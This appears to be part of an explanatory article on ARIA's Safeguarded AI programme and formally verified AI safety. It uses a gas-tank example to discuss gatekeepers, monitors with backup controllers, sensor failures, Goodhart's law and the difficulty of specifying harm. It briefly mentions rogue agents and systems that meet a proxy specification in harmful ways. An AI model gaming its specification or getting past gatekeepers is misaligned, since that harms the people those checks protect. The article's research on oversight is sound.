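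Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2 and property-based tests like Kiro's are at level 3. A proven upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9, or level 10 if people can follow the proof, as they can here. Only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. Testing alone would take more than three years even for this tank, because the engineers would need about 30,000 hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per hour. The result would hold only while conditions stayed the same.

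The specification is still incomplete because a controller that never fills the tank also satisfies it. The engineers would have to add a requirement about supplying gas.

### How ARIA's programme changed

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple, to build such systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that February, describes a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within a safety specification. One part of the programme would build modelling languages and tools, another would develop AI systems to use them, and a third would apply them in areas such as energy and healthcare. Nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

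In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of this plan that was to develop specialised AI systems, and moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway, and that the agency would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though it let the first-round projects finish. The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

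Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives a second reason for the change. The original programme was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on this now looks less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

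### Interfaces for experts

The work on interfaces continued through these changes. ARIA's 2025 call offered £14.2 million for it and for the software that stores and checks the models. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to review. The interfaces should let experts write these with an AI assistant, in text or diagrams, and should show them counterexamples and hidden assumptions. For example, an interface might show the tank's engineers a run in which two surges in a row bring the tank to 11 bar, and they might then remember that surges on this pipe tend to come in clusters. Like the traces that Greenman and colleagues gave their participants, a single run is probably easier to judge than the formula.

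The experts also have to agree. A plant's owner and its neighbours may disagree about whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 per hour is acceptable, and a proof can't settle that disagreement. ARIA funds six teams, from fields including economics, law and philosophy, to work on such questions. Ammann's plan mentions group deliberation and mathematical methods for bargaining over risk.

Several tools exist, at different stages:

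- **CatColab** lets people build formal models together. Since version 0.6, users can join diagrams of stocks and flows at the stocks they share, as Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describes.
- **Petrinaut**, from the software company HASH, is a free editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens that move from place to place as events happen. Its AI assistant interviews the expert before it draws anything.
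- **Brunch** also works by interview and turns a rough project idea into a structured specification. HASH's *Brunch* warns that the software is immature and advises against using it yet.
- **GAIOS**, which Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* presents, is a platform meant to connect the programme's modelling tools and keep track of versions.

HASH leads the interface strand and is applying the programme's methods to pharmaceutical supply chains. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), the company's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, reports that a process that seems to have 10 steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches, and that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in experts' heads. Ciaran Morinan, its chief technology officer, adds that different people sometimes meant completely different things by the words "model" and "specification".

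The research lab Ink & Switch hosts a detailed example from the CatColab project, although it concerns airline data, not machinery. The data come in three tables, which list tickets, the one-way journeys on each ticket, and the flights in each journey. The user first asks a language model for a loose schema in which every flight links to its journey and its ticket, and every journey links to its ticket. The user then tightens it by adding rules, such as this one:

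flight → journey → ticket = flight → ticket

A flight's direct link to a ticket must lead to the same ticket as the links through its journey. A type checker, not the language model, tests this on the data. If the rule holds, the direct link is redundant and the user can delete it. The language model also generates candidate rules of its own, such as that every ticket has at least one journey. Many fit the data, but some don't.

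This division of labour catches rules that contradict the data, but a false rule can still fit the data by chance. If the tank's records contained no two surges in a row, the rule "a surge never follows another" would pass, and someone who knows the pipe would have to reject it. Neither Ammann's plan nor ARIA's interview with HASH gives figures on how often experts notice such errors.

### When the world model is wrong

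Critics of the approach object that no complete set of rules describes the physical world, because biology and chemistry are too complicated. They add that even with perfect rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes the biological modelling that some proposals would need as "wildly past the state of the art".

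The tank example shows how much can depend on one assumption. Suppose a sticking valve makes half of all surges continue into the next minute, while surges remain as common overall. The chance of exceeding 10 bar within an hour is then about 1%, a hundred times what the specification allows. The proof is still valid, but its assumptions don't hold for this tank. SWE-Proof similarly relies on axioms about unchanged code, but it could test them by running the code millions of times.

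Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, an ε of 1 in 100,000 per minute gives a 0.06% chance that the model fails within an hour. That is ten times the risk calculated in the proof and six times the permitted total. To stay within the specification, ε would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million. Establishing this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about eight years without an error. The guarantee then accounts for errors in the model, but most of the work is measuring the world, and a better proof doesn't help with that.

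Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a model inside a neural network may be impossible for people to inspect or for a verifier to use, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. Also, an attacker only has to predict how one plan will turn out, whereas the verifier must cover everything that could go wrong.

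One suggestion for handling human behaviour is to describe a range of possible actions instead of predicting one, and to require a safety proof that covers them all. Engineers designing the controls for a vented tank, for example, would not need to guess what an operator will do. But if the range includes blocking the vent, no control program can be proved safe.

Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and people who build a world model at least write them down. An engineer who reads "independently of what happens in other minutes" can dispute that assumption. A monitor can also check for signs that an assumption has failed and switch to a simpler backup controller. For instance, after two surges in one day, the backup could shut off the supply. Both Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann include a monitor and backup of this kind.

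Even then, the monitor can check only the readings from its sensors. If the pressure gauge sticks at 7 bar, the controller keeps filling the tank, and the pressure passes the limit within four minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to sensors and chips and using hardware that reveals tampering. The model would then cover more of the plant, but the proofs would still depend on physical assumptions about those parts.

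### Can anyone specify harm?

A ban on harm is harder to specify than a pressure limit. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can specify something measurable instead, but a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). The tank's specification is open to the same problem because it covers only pressure, so a controller could satisfy it by venting poisonous gas into a busy street.

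One reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. A specification can require that a car not hit pedestrians without defining what it means for the car's camera to recognise one correctly. Another is to be stricter than necessary, for example by forbidding all venting while people are nearby. Such a specification is unsound because it rejects some acceptable behaviour, but that may be acceptable here. Ammann's plan also allows limits on how much a system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, so that it isn't blamed for harm that would have happened anyway.

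For concepts that are hard to define, such as injury, Dalrymple and colleagues would have a neural network classify situations and use its output inside a logical formula. The proof is then only as reliable as the network's classifications. They expect AI to help by criticising specifications and finding cases in which two candidates differ, much as TiCoder does for programs. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal too, which is a fair reply to people who prefer those approaches but doesn't make harm easier to define.

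### The retreat to narrower targets

The replies work best where both the world model and the specification can be small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest near-term uses such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. If the synthesiser's specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs no model of how a pathogen affects the body. But it offers no protection against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list, and recognising those would require the kind of biology that Hatfield-Dodds considers out of reach.

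ARIA's turn to cybersecurity reduces the problem in the same way. ARIA describes its call for security projects as asking for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", so the world model only has to describe what an attacker can do. There is good evidence that this can work from HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann notes that the effort of writing proofs used to grow too fast with the size of the system, which is the limitation AI now seems most able to change.

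Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety, and thinks that building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The first point seems right. A verified firewall can keep a rogue agent out of a power station, but it doesn't limit what an agent with legitimate access does there, which the original gatekeeper was supposed to do. Ammann still hopes to extend the programme to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and proofs about those systems would again need a model of the physical world.
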